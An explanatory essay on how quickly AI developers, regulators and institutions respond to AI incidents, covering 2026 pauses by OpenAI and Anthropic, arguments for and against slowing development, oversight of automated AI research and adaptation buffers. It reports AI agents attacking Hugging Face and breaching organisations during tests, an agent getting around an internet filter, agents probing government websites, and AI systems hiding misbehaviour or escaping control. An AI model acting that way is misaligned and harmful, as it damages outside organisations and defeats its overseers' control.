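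Several incidents in 2026 give examples, with dates, of how fast developers respond. OpenAI's technical report and press accounts describe how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported breaches by Anthropic's models, also during tests. Press Trust of India (2026) reported that an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training.

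| Incident | Event | Public disclosure | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face | OpenAI begins containment on 20 July |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | 30 July, by Anthropic | By 31 August, Anthropic has announced a pause in some higher-risk training |
| OpenAI agent gets around an internet filter | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI stops the training run and announces a wider pause |

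OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, nine days after the attack began. Nine days would be very fast for a regulator, but the attack had already been over for a week, so containment could only prevent further attacks.

Three cases can't establish a typical response time or show whether responses are getting faster. People can count only incidents that somebody has noticed and disclosed, which leaves out the slowest responses, those to incidents nobody has found yet. The starting date can also be unclear. The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer, which would make the response time weeks or months instead of five days. Reports also mention intrusions into Australian government websites, but calculating a response time requires a date for each step.

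Containment may also be inadequate. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions. This shows that the July measures hadn't solved the general problem of keeping agents within their limits, though it doesn't prove that they failed, because the incidents were different.

### Slowing down development

If institutions can't respond faster, developers could give them more time. OpenAI did so briefly in August 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a later, reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on models it intended to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It also delayed its largest planned training run until the end of August. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again,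 and it later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.

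The second essay also announced a delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for part of the delay.

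If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. The six-week delay postpones that growth but doesn't slow the growth that follows. Six weeks may be enough for a company to fix its security, but California took nine months from introducing SB 53 to signing it.

Amodei's proposed legislation would have a more lasting effect. It would require companies to assess risks both before training a model and before releasing it, and would let a regulator block dangerous releases. The Chinese edition of the UA.News article, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, describes a further proposal to make companies wait, initially for about 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Safety work would get limited exceptions, and regulators could extend the wait.

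This would impose the kind of minimum round length that Ord analysed. A company could complete at most four to six rounds a year, but growth could still be very fast, so the power to extend the wait matters more than its initial length.

OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, would limit how far AI may surpass people and raise the limit as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had reliable safeguards for one level of capability before moving to the next. OpenAI suggests tracking progress with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 10% chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Gwern pointed out about GPT-3 that a smooth trend in predicting text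 doesn't show what a model will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues note that a growing share of improvement comes from work done after initial training, which a limit on pretraining perplexity could miss.

### The case against slowing down

A company that slows down alone may let its competitors overtake it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which hid the 737 Max's limitations while under pressure to catch up with Airbus. It contrasts this with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists working on DNA agreed on safety measures, and says commercial rivals rarely show the same restraint.

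Legislation could remove this disadvantage among American companies, but it would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept working at the same pace, four to eight delays of six weeks would use up that lead. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China. His administration has supported some less restrictive measures, including an incident hotline with China and a voluntary accord under which companies promised internal controls and outside audits.

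Others distrust the companies' motives or the proposed remedy. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposes a slowdown, though his company earns more when developers buy more chips. An agreement between rivals to slow down could violate competition law, according to UA.News, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal.

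Critics on the other side think Anthropic isn't slowing down nearly enough. Anthropic hopes its safety practices will push competitors to match them, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". But he admits that leading the field also accelerates it. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the safety benefit justifies the acceleration.

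Events since October give each side some support. Anthropic delayed a major training run without an incident forcing it to, and investors evidently didn't panic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although a broker also recommended them that day, which may explain the rise. But frontier models have kept advancing. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that by late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, two months after its September pause, and that Google's new Gemini Neon was receiving very positive feedback. Amodei's principles for legislation remain proposals. Developers have shown that they can choose to wait for weeks, but not that they can wait as long as it takes to make most laws.

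### Oversight when AI does the research

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, examine whether people could still oversee AI research if AI did more of it. They define the oversight gap as

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can increase the need for human oversight because AI works faster, may make more mistakes, and could raise the stakes of each decision. It might also reduce the oversight people achieve, since companies could employ fewer researchers, and those who remained could lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors.

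But automating routine work could also give researchers more time to check results. AI agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously in ways that would be unacceptable for human staff. Better AI could make fewer errors and help find those that remain.

Oversight can improve even as more decisions go unreviewed. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 decisions a week that need review, and people review 90 of them. If AI triples the decisions to 300 and helps people review 180, oversight doubles, but the number of unreviewed decisions rises from 10 to 120. Much the same happened with code review at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

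Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that companies and governments could track, but report no results for them. They suggest looking at several together. For instance, if a laboratory used AI for more high-stakes decisions while people found more faults in AI's work, that would be a stronger warning than either change alone. Governments could collect commercially sensitive figures in confidence. This would help because, according to Bengio and colleagues, companies know much more about their systems than regulators do and often use more capable systems internally than they have released.

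### Using AI to adapt faster

AI could also help institutions respond. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI forecasting could give earlier warning of attacks, and that defensive tools could arrive before the capabilities they defend against. But they warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour.

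How much AI could speed up an institution depends on what is slowing it down. AI could help a regulator read thousands of public comments, compare drafts or search incident reports. But 27 countries would still have had to agree on the AI Act, and companies would still have had to change their products. If AI had halved the 37 months of negotiation and left the preparation time unchanged, the first high-risk duties would still have come more than five years after the proposal. Chan and colleagues observe that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI, and that time pressure could lead to hasty or unenforceable restrictions.

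AI can help more where it does the protective work itself, such as finding and fixing software faults. But someone still has to install the fixes, and a hospital may not be able to shut down its systems to install a fix on the day it is ready.

### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation matters because controlling who has a capability gets harder as the number of developers grows. Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that control also gets harder over time, because matching any fixed level of performance gets much cheaper, even though training the best model costs more each year. A capability that first needs one of the world's largest computing clusters may run on a good laptop a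 couple of years later.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. In that period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could use the time to help power companies improve their computer security, or to screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. According to Zvi, the United States now has a national policy on screening synthetic DNA orders.

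Good forecasts and tests let people start preparing for a dangerous capability earlier, and delaying the release of freely available models gives them longer to prepare. Suppose testers foresee a capability six months before it appears, and it takes another 18 months to become widely available. Defenders then have 24 months. That would be enough time to put a law in place as quickly as SB 53, but not one that took as long as the AI Act's high-risk rules. If power companies needed three years to replace vulnerable equipment, they would still be exposed for a year.

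The buffer can also end early. Anyone who steals a model's weights has its capabilities immediately, so the security work done during Anthropic's six-week delay may gain defenders more time than the delay itself. New techniques could also make models that are already widely available much better at hacking. Toner thinks that if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years, the buffers may be too short to prevent catastrophe.

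The approach also assumes that the danger comes from people who don't yet have the technology. Toner is much less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape their developers' control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own tests, so their target had no buffer in which to prepare.
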